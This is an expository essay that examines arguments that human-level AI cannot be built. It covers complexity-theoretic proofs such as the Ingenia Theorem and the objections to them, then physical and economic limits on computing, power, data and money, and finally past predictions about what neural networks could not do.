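Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

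A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* for an algorithm *A* such that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*),

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the chance that *A* does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, so *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat chance. Both *ε*(*n*) and *δ*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as they are at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. If 4 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, and *d* is 2, then *A* has to act like a person only 4.0001% of the time, and Ingenia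 has to find such an *A* only once in a million attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately require this little of Ingenia. They reason that if even this task is intractable, the one real engineers face must be at least as hard.

To show that it is intractable, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string of bits, *x*, with a label, *y*, that is either 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a minute margin. The problem is to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard. The proof then runs as follows:

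1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and run *M* on the examples many times.
3. Test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that no program beats chance.
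5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with a high probability of being right. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is "so astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind" that claims of inevitable AGI are false. They call such systems "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them properly. They also argue that building the mind in pieces would not help, because a quick way to make and combine the pieces would be a quick way to make the whole.

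### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, an engineer at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes the meaning of *D* halfway through. *D* starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on examples from that distribution. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

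The proof does work if *M* has to learn from every distribution that a fast process can generate, and the appendix to the 2024 paper does require a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which Guerzhoy notes has been well known since the 1980s. To apply it to human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, because a problem that is hard in general can still have easy cases. 3-SAT is NP-hard, for example, but a particular guest list can be settled quickly if each of its conditions mentions only two guests.

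Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. When people play chess, for instance, their moves follow the rules, which exclude nearly every possible string of symbols.

Guerzhoy also checks whether the argument proves too much. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "a program that classifies the photographs in ImageNet" and prove that intractable too. But in 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, well. One could also substitute the easy task of telling bright images from dark ones.

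The proof has no condition about how broad a task is, and the reduction involves only two possible behaviours, so the theorem covers narrow tasks such as sorting photographs as well as general intelligence. In the preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that restates the theorem, Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless accept that AI may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Photographs are also complex enough to count, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, so *n* is not small.

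Children are an even better test case, because they learn to behave like people largely from examples of people's behaviour, and they do it in a few years. If thinking is computation, their learning is a computation too. Evolution presumably gave them a head start, a brain suited to the kinds of patterns they will meet, but the theorem covers every method, including those with a head start. It doesn't show that either children or machines can't learn human behaviour, because neither has to learn every possible pattern to do so.

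Language models also make it hard to accept the 2024 paper's conclusion that existing AI fails even the theorem's low standard. Almost no random string of a hundred letters is a sentence, so a chatbot that answers in relevant English beats chance by an enormous factor. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows, and that performance must eventually collapse. But they would then need to say how large *n* has to be, and the theorem gives no figure.

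The theorem is also about imitating people. As Rapaport argues, a machine could do people's work without behaving as they would, and much of the AI-generated mathematics of 2026 was valuable because no person had produced it.

### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that it is beyond repair. One is that somebody would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically. Van Rooij and colleagues place one restriction on *D*, that a polynomial-time process can generate it, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij treats this as significant. But that restriction still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce. It also allows labels made by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can learn the pattern.

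A defender of the proof might argue that people can follow algorithms, so some of what they do may be as hard to predict as a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They use pen and paper, and if the data include what they wrote along the way, the learner's task becomes easier. If the algorithm is known, the data may contain a program for it. The task can be made impossible by withholding information, for example by asking a learner to predict messages enciphered with a secret random key. But no human observer could predict those messages either, so failing to do so would not put a machine below human level.

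The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others before it has any data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was of a type that detects the same small shapes anywhere in an image, which suits photographs. A proof that AGI is intractable would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy concedes that engineers may never find a good bias, but knows of no proof that they can't.

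So the question remains open. Guerzhoy hasn't proved that a machine can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that improving test scores aren't enough to show that it is. But they also call success astronomically unlikely, which a worst-case theorem can't support because it gives no probability for any particular case.

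Van Rooij and Guest don't answer any of this in their 2026 article. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI", citing the 2024 theorem, and don't mention Guerzhoy. The published version is somewhat more cautious than the preprint about whether machine learning could ever produce a workable account of general cognition, but the theorem is unchanged.

### No free lunch

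An older result leads to the same dispute about structure. The no-free-lunch theorem, as Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise it, holds that all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose, for example, that each case has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible cases, and a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each. There are 256 such rules. A learner who has seen the answers to seven cases has ruled out all but two rules, which give different answers for the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, any learner would have exactly a one-half chance of guessing the last answer.

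Brcic and Yampolskiy connect this with a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald found so far fits the rule "emeralds are green", but it also fits "emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards", so observation alone isn't enough to tell which rule is true. People choose the first because they already expect the world to be regular in certain ways.

The theorem shows that no method can learn well without some assumption about the world. It is no obstacle to AI in particular, since it applies equally to people, who have learned a great deal. The world's rules aren't a random draw from all possible rules, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods beat others once a problem has more structure.

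The Ingenia Theorem is harder to dismiss than this, because one of its two cases guarantees that a short, fast program fits the data perfectly. So a learner can know that a simple pattern exists and still be unable to find it quickly. But short programs include both hash functions and the rules of chess, so anyone who applies the theorem to people still has to say which kind of pattern human behaviour resembles.

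### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even as a result about arbitrary patterns, the Ingenia Theorem depends on an unproved assumption about NP-hard problems. A stronger assumption of this type turned out to be false in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was about how quickly the time needed for 3-SAT must grow. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the exact statement: for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*cn*) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. Trying every choice of guests corresponds to *c* = 1. Researchers had lowered that to about 0.4, and the hypothesis was that they could not lower it past some number above zero.

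OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that have no such floor. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))),

where the O allows for a constant factor. The exponent is *n* multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below *cn* for every *c*, however small. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factor, it reaches half of *n* only when *n* is 2^256, or about 10^77. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Nobody could even write down a problem that large.

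The refutation still shows that an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists other NP-hard problems that benefit from the refutation, such as finding a small set of junctions that touches every road in a network. The new methods don't obviously help if the chosen junctions must also form a connected group.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Standing in December 2026 |
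|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Polynomial-time methods for NP-hard problems | Open |
| NP ⊄ BPP | The same, even for methods that use random choices and sometimes err | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Solving 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps, for any fixed *ε* > 0 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Solving 3-SAT in 2^(*cn*) steps for every *c* > 0, however small | False |

The Ingenia Theorem depends on the assumption in the second row, because the procedure in its proof uses random samples and can occasionally be wrong. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so the October result doesn't refute the theorem.

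It does weaken the step from "not polynomial" to "astronomical". Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources", but their theorem rules out only polynomial time and gives no rate of growth. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual way to get a rate. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, and show that many of the old results still hold almost unchanged. The strength of the resulting bound depends on the reduction. If the reduction turns a 3-SAT problem of size *s* into a new problem of size *s*^*b*, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out solving the new problem in roughly 2^(*L*^(1/*b*)) steps, where *L* is the length of its input. If *b* is 1, this number is astronomical for any sizeable input. If *b* is 10 and the input is a million bits long, it is about 16, too few steps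 for the bound to matter. To claim that Ingenia's task takes astronomical resources at a realistic size, one would need a figure like *b* for that task.

In practice, engineers often solve large NP-hard problems because the cases they meet have structure they can use. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who has written about P versus NP for decades, calls this situation "Optiland" in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). In Optiland, people get most of the benefits they would have if P equalled NP, while their secret codes stay unbreakable. Codes stay hard to break because their designers work to remove any pattern an attacker could use, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be unlearnable.

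Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, also questions whether sceptics may assume that P ≠ NP. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If P ≠ NP makes producing such creatures intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP, although he admits that this position is unpopular. But his own objection from 2024 gives a simpler explanation, which is that the problem evolution solved may not be one of those that P ≠ NP would make hard.

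## Energy, chips, data and money

The Ingenia Theorem gives no figure for the resources that human-level AI would need. Physicists and engineers can supply some figures, and many people who doubt AGI rely on those. These doubters accept that a thinking machine is possible, but expect it to need more electricity, chips, data or money than anyone can provide.

### Landauer's limit and the brain's 20 watts

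In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) always releases at least a certain amount of heat,

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, *E* is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. If it spent all of that energy on erasing bits at the minimum price, it could erase about 7 × 10^21 of them per second.

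Engineers often measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions or multiplications it can do each second on numbers in a format like scientific notation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives a speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s on four-bit numbers for Rubin, the processor Nvidia launched in January 2026. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* puts its power use at about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Each operation therefore takes around 4 × 10^-14 joules, more than ten million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, so the true gap is smaller, but even at a hundred bits per operation the chip would use over 100,000 times the minimum.

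Landauer's limit is a barrier in principle, but today's chips are far from reaching it. Engineers may get stuck well before then, because moving electrical charge along wires also takes energy.

### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer must be to match the brain at cognitive tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, relying most on one that counts signals between neurons. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s).

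Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit to estimate the most computation a brain could do. If every operation erases at least one bit, a 20-watt brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 operations a second. He didn't consider this argument conclusive. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough for a computer to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would need more than 10^21. He warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, partly because the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

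In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), Tim Dettmers, now at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, reached a much higher figure of about 10^21 FLOP/s. He treated each neuron as a small neural network because the branches that carry signals to the cell body also do some processing. He called the figure a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes.

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, questioned Dettmers's decision to multiply the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches, as if a computer had to do a separate sum for every pair. Most synapses aren't on most branches, so a computer could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches. The work would then grow with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. Dettmers also multiplied by 25 to pair five recent moments at the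 synapse with five at the branch, whereas Byrnes would store the neuron's current state and update it. With these and similar changes, Byrnes got a result about 50,000 times lower, though he did not offer it as his own estimate.

Landauer's limit is another reason to doubt the higher figure. A brain performing 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts would have enough energy per operation to erase only about seven bits, so it would have to run remarkably close to the thermodynamic minimum.

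| Estimate of the brain's speed | Rubin processors needed to match it | Power they would use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s, low end of Carlsmith's range | 1/5,000 of one | Under half a watt |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, probably enough according to Carlsmith | 1/50 of one | About 40 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, high end of his range | 2 | About 4 kilowatts |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, Dettmers's estimate | 20,000 | About 40 megawatts |

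Even the figure in the last row is attainable. ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips engineering conference that Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin processors at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Companies can buy that much power, although it is five million times what a brain uses.

Speed is only one requirement. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain but lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapse strengths. A Rubin processor holds 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 35,000 of them, even if a fiftieth of one could do the arithmetic. The software must also be developed, and training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture and a billion times as many to train. The comparison with the brain makes a lack of raw speed an unlikely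 obstacle, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to use that speed.

### Two earlier forecasts of hard limits

In 2015 Dettmers also forecast when computers would reach his figure for the brain, 10^21 FLOP/s. He started from the fastest supercomputer's 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that involves moving a lot of data. The increase would take 21 doublings, which meant 2037 if speed doubled every year or so, 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and 2078 if it doubled every three. He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic, because transistors would shrink to a handful of atoms by about 2025 and growth might slow from there.

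His forecast has held up on that benchmark so far. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, led it in 2025 with 1.74 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 30 times the 2015 figure but still about 60,000 times too slow. But AI doesn't need the very precise numbers used in physics simulations, and chip makers have designed processors to exploit this, so a Rubin data centre can pass 10^21 on paper only eleven years after the forecast. Nvidia's rating is too generous, though, because it leaves out the time processors spend waiting for data.

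By 2020 Dettmers had become more pessimistic. In *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), an online discussion, he predicted that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He said the size of atoms, the heat a chip can shed and the speed of light would all become hard limits "within a couple of years". He expected at most a hundredfold further gain, and perhaps another ten- to hundredfold from network designs that spread better over many chips. He thought that if quantum computers did not produce AGI in about 2035 to 2037, nothing would.

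The industry did not come to a halt within a couple of years. Nvidia's best chip in 2020, the A100, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its Rubin chip does 160 times as many four-bit operations. The computation used for training grew even faster, because companies also bought more chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, more than 1,600 times as many. The forecast was more accurate about memory speed, which improved only 14-fold, from 1.6 terabytes a second on the A100 to 22 on Rubin.

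Dettmers also used a demanding definition of AGI, which ruled out any system that makes "silly" mistakes. He said that if such mistakes were allowed, he would more or less agree with another forecaster, Ethan Perez, who saw a 25% chance of reaching AGI with existing techniques, most likely around 2029.

Another participant in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* answered the point about the speed of light by comparing computers with brains. A signal takes about five milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of the moon could therefore exchange signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. The speed of light limits how well a huge cluster of chips can work together on training, but it doesn't stop a machine from thinking at human speed.

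### Dettmers's argument from the cost of moving data

Dettmers (2025) made the fullest version of the case in December 2025, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He complained that people who write about AGI treat computing as abstract, although "computation is physical". To do anything useful, a computer has to bring numbers together from different places and then combine them. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed to combine numbers, but the resources needed to move them, he argues, grow with the square of the distance. Chips therefore keep a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits and larger, slower ones further away. Memory already takes up nearly all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

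Rubin, for example, can do 5 × 10^16 operations a second but fetch only 2.2 × 10^13 bytes a second from its main memory, so a program has to perform about 2,300 operations on each byte to keep the processor fully busy. Training can come fairly close to that because it handles many examples at once, but a chatbot writing a single reply word by word falls far short.

Dettmers also argues that chips have run out of large gains. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since depended on one-time improvements. They added circuits for multiplying matrices, then faster memory, and they shortened the numbers used in calculations from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, which leaves little room to shorten them further. He expects the gains from better ways of wiring chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks the transformer, the network design behind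 most language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

He combines this with a general rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Language models roughly follow this rule. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error fell in proportion to about *C*^-0.05, where *C* is the computing used in training. Each 10% cut in the error therefore multiplies the computing needed by about eight. While chips improved exponentially, developers could use more computing without a matching rise in costs. Dettmers believes that they now have to pay for the full increase, and that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

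Unlike purely cognitive definitions of AGI, his includes physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. Robots need a lot of data to learn, and data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He also thinks most of what remains to be automated isn't worth automating. He doesn't need a robot to unload the dishwasher, for example, if he can do it in two minutes. This last point is about demand, and one reader replied that robots could be very valuable in dementia and elder care.

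He still thought AI was useful. A month later he published a guide, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* In it he disclosed that an AI model, working from his dictation, had written more than 95% of both the guide and the essay against AGI.

### The replies, and the year since

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more out of existing hardware, because leading training runs often use only about 20% of what their chips could do, and systems that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models people were judging had been trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had hardly come into use.

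The 20% figure is right for at least one large model, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, calculated it from Meta's own numbers. But the figure is a little misleading, because Meta trained with eight-bit numbers, which double a chip's theoretical speed. At 16 bits, the same number of operations per second would have been about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Much of the unused capacity exists because chips can't get data fast enough, which is Dettmers's complaint.

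Even perfect efficiency would give only a one-time fivefold increase in training speed. Training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so that increase equals little more than a year of growth. The chip analyst Dylan Patel is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing the model, its software and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and the hundredfold gain is still only a possibility.

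Another objection is that the argument covers only today's digital processors. Readers of the essay, among them Brower (2025), in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen*, thought it should have considered analogue parts such as memristors, which store a number as an electrical resistance and can multiply by it without moving it elsewhere. Nobody has built a leading AI model on such hardware. But if the problem is the distance between memory and arithmetic, it is a limit of today's method of computing, and brains avoid it while using 20 watts.

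The two men agreed more than their titles suggest when they debated in January. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both thought that AI agents had become valuable for programming and that usefulness mattered more than the label AGI.

Nvidia's Rubin processor is evidence against the claim that processors would "no longer improve meaningfully". Tom's Hardware lists it as five times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, at running models and 3.5 times as fast at training them. PNY, which sells Nvidia's products, advertises that Rubin produces ten times as much text per megawatt on one large model and can complete the same training run with a quarter of the processors, though these figures are for favourable cases. The gain is still large for one generation, although some of it comes from a bigger chip that uses more power, and some may never reach users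 because Rubin's memory is only about 2.75 times as fast as Blackwell's.

His "one, maybe two" years of scaling run until December 2027, so that forecast is still open. He had also suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau, with no more meaningful improvements after it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted that. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so he could still be right that scaling itself is becoming less worth its cost.

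### How far training can grow by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run each of several limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
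| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, they concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the computing they estimate for GPT-4 and 400 times their estimate for Grok 4. They disagree with Dettmers less than it seems, because he mainly asked how much better each chip could get, while they also counted how many more chips companies could buy.

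**Electricity** slows AI's growth more than it raises its cost. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A big nuclear reactor supplies about one. Even 16 gigawatts is only about 3% of the nearly 500 the United States uses on average, but power lines, transformers and gas turbines take years to order and install. Developers can easily afford to pay extra to get power sooner, because a Rubin processor costs tens of thousands of dollars and uses only about $1,600 of electricity a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

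In normal times, a shortage of **chips** would also delay progress rather than stop it. Sevilla and colleagues expected manufacturers to be able to supply a single training run with the equivalent of about 100 million H100s (Nvidia's main AI processor in 2023), with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The bottlenecks are the stacked memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, and factories for both take years to build. The more serious danger is that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI processors, mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could stop the supply of new processors for years, though that would still be a practical obstacle, however long it lasted.

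**Data** once seemed likely to run out first. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Will Scaling Work?*, a 2023 dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic calculates that developers have 100,000 times less data than they need, and doubts that synthetic data (examples written by a model) will fill the gap. Epoch AI later estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Behemoth trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, some of them from images and video.

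Dettmers's own group has since shown one way round the shortage. In January 2026 Dettmers described how the group trained a programming model, at first with only 32 processors, by giving an existing model working code and telling it to fix a bug that wasn't there. The existing model found other things to improve, and its attempts became training examples. The researchers kept those that partly agreed with a second attempt, without testing them for correctness. The resulting model could match or beat the existing one on a company's private code. It's less clear that the method can improve the best models, since it needs a capable model to start from, and it works in programming partly because code is plentiful. In mathematics, a proof checker can separate good examples from bad. Robotics has neither plentiful examples nor an automatic checker, so the shortage of data remains a serious practical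 obstacle there. For most office work, the shortage looks more like an added cost.

**Money** is the limit that could stop growth most suddenly. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and investors can change their minds much faster than an electricity company can build a power station. Some did in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed doubts about financing and about returns on AI spending among the causes.

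A fall of this size makes new data centres harder to finance, but existing ones can keep running. Microsoft and Google can pay for much construction from the profits of their other businesses, whereas AI companies that lose money depend on investors. A deeper crash could halt the growth of training for several years.

Investors could also lose money because AI does well. Dettmers warned that expensive data centres would lose much of their value if small companies matched the leading models through better software, or if people could run open models cheaply on other chips. AI would then become cheaper and more widespread while the companies that built the data centres struggled. A financial bust would therefore be poor evidence that the technology had failed.

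Even if investors stay confident, the computing used for training can't keep growing at its present rate far beyond 2030. If the run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs $200 billion of hardware, and chips deliver a third more computing per dollar each year, four more years of fourfold annual growth would raise the cost to about $16 trillion, roughly a seventh of the world's annual output. Growth would have to slow well before that, unless AI had made the world economy much larger. Nobody knows whether human-level AI, on the stricter definitions, needs more computing than developers can afford by then.

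## Limits predicted for neural networks, and what became of them

Even with unlimited money and chips, a neural network might be the wrong kind of machine for human-level AI. Critics have argued since the 1960s that networks lack some ability that people have. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT backed one such argument with a proof of what a single-layer network can and cannot do.

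### The XOR proof

The simplest such network, a perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when they differ. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give a short proof that no weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and constant *b* can produce it. Each possible input sets a condition:

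| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | *b* < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*. Since *b* is negative, −*b* is positive, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be positive too, which contradicts the last condition. A perceptron therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong, whatever its weights.

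A second layer removes the limit. Two units are placed between the inputs and the output, and each passes on a 1 if its total is above zero and a 0 otherwise. One computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5, so it passes on a 1 if at least one input is 1. The other computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5, so it passes on a 1 only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second result and 0.5 from the first, and outputs a 1 if the total is above zero, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

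Minsky and Papert knew that networks with extra layers could do more. They guessed that research on them would be "sterile", but described this as an intuition that somebody should check. These networks were hard to train because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 usually gives the same output after a tiny change in a weight, so the error can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve and worked backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight had contributed to it.

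In the meantime, many people thought the theorem's limits applied to neural networks in general, and funding for AI fell in the mid-1970s. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar warn against this reading and doubt that mathematics alone caused the fall in funding, since economics and weak hardware also contributed.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a later theorem. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check) to decide whether a network with just two middle units can fit a given list of examples perfectly. Like the Ingenia Theorem, this is a worst-case result. Engineers, who have ordinary data and can accept a small error, train networks with billions of weights.

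### Predictions precise enough to check

Later critics rarely had a theorem, but some of them were specific about what networks would fail to do.

**Compositional language.** In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and argued that neural networks didn't explain why. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the idea by teaching networks commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", but the networks nearly always failed at "jump twice". They concluded that the recurrent networks of the time could not combine known parts systematically. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a language model to solve at least 99% of the same test by showing it 14 examples of how to break a command into pieces. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network that combined made-up words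 about as well as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that such a network has only learned to imitate a system of symbols, but that is a dispute about how the network works.

**Common sense.** Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the end of that year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Text evidently contains enough indirect information for a model to learn this, even if nobody ever wrote it down.

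**Multi-step reasoning.** In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical argument that long answers were bound to go wrong. Suppose that each token a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 5,000-token answer will be right less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that every error is permanent. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. o1 could correct its earlier mistakes, and it did better when it wrote more. LeCun had allowed that a "major redesign" might solve the problem. Whether o1 was one is debatable, since most of the change was in the training.

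**Planning.** Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argued in early 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves. One of their tests was a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. Nearly every model failed a version that gave the same moves misleading names. Later that year, they found that o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones, though it did much worse on puzzles that required long plans. Kambhampati classified o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so his original claim about language models could stand.

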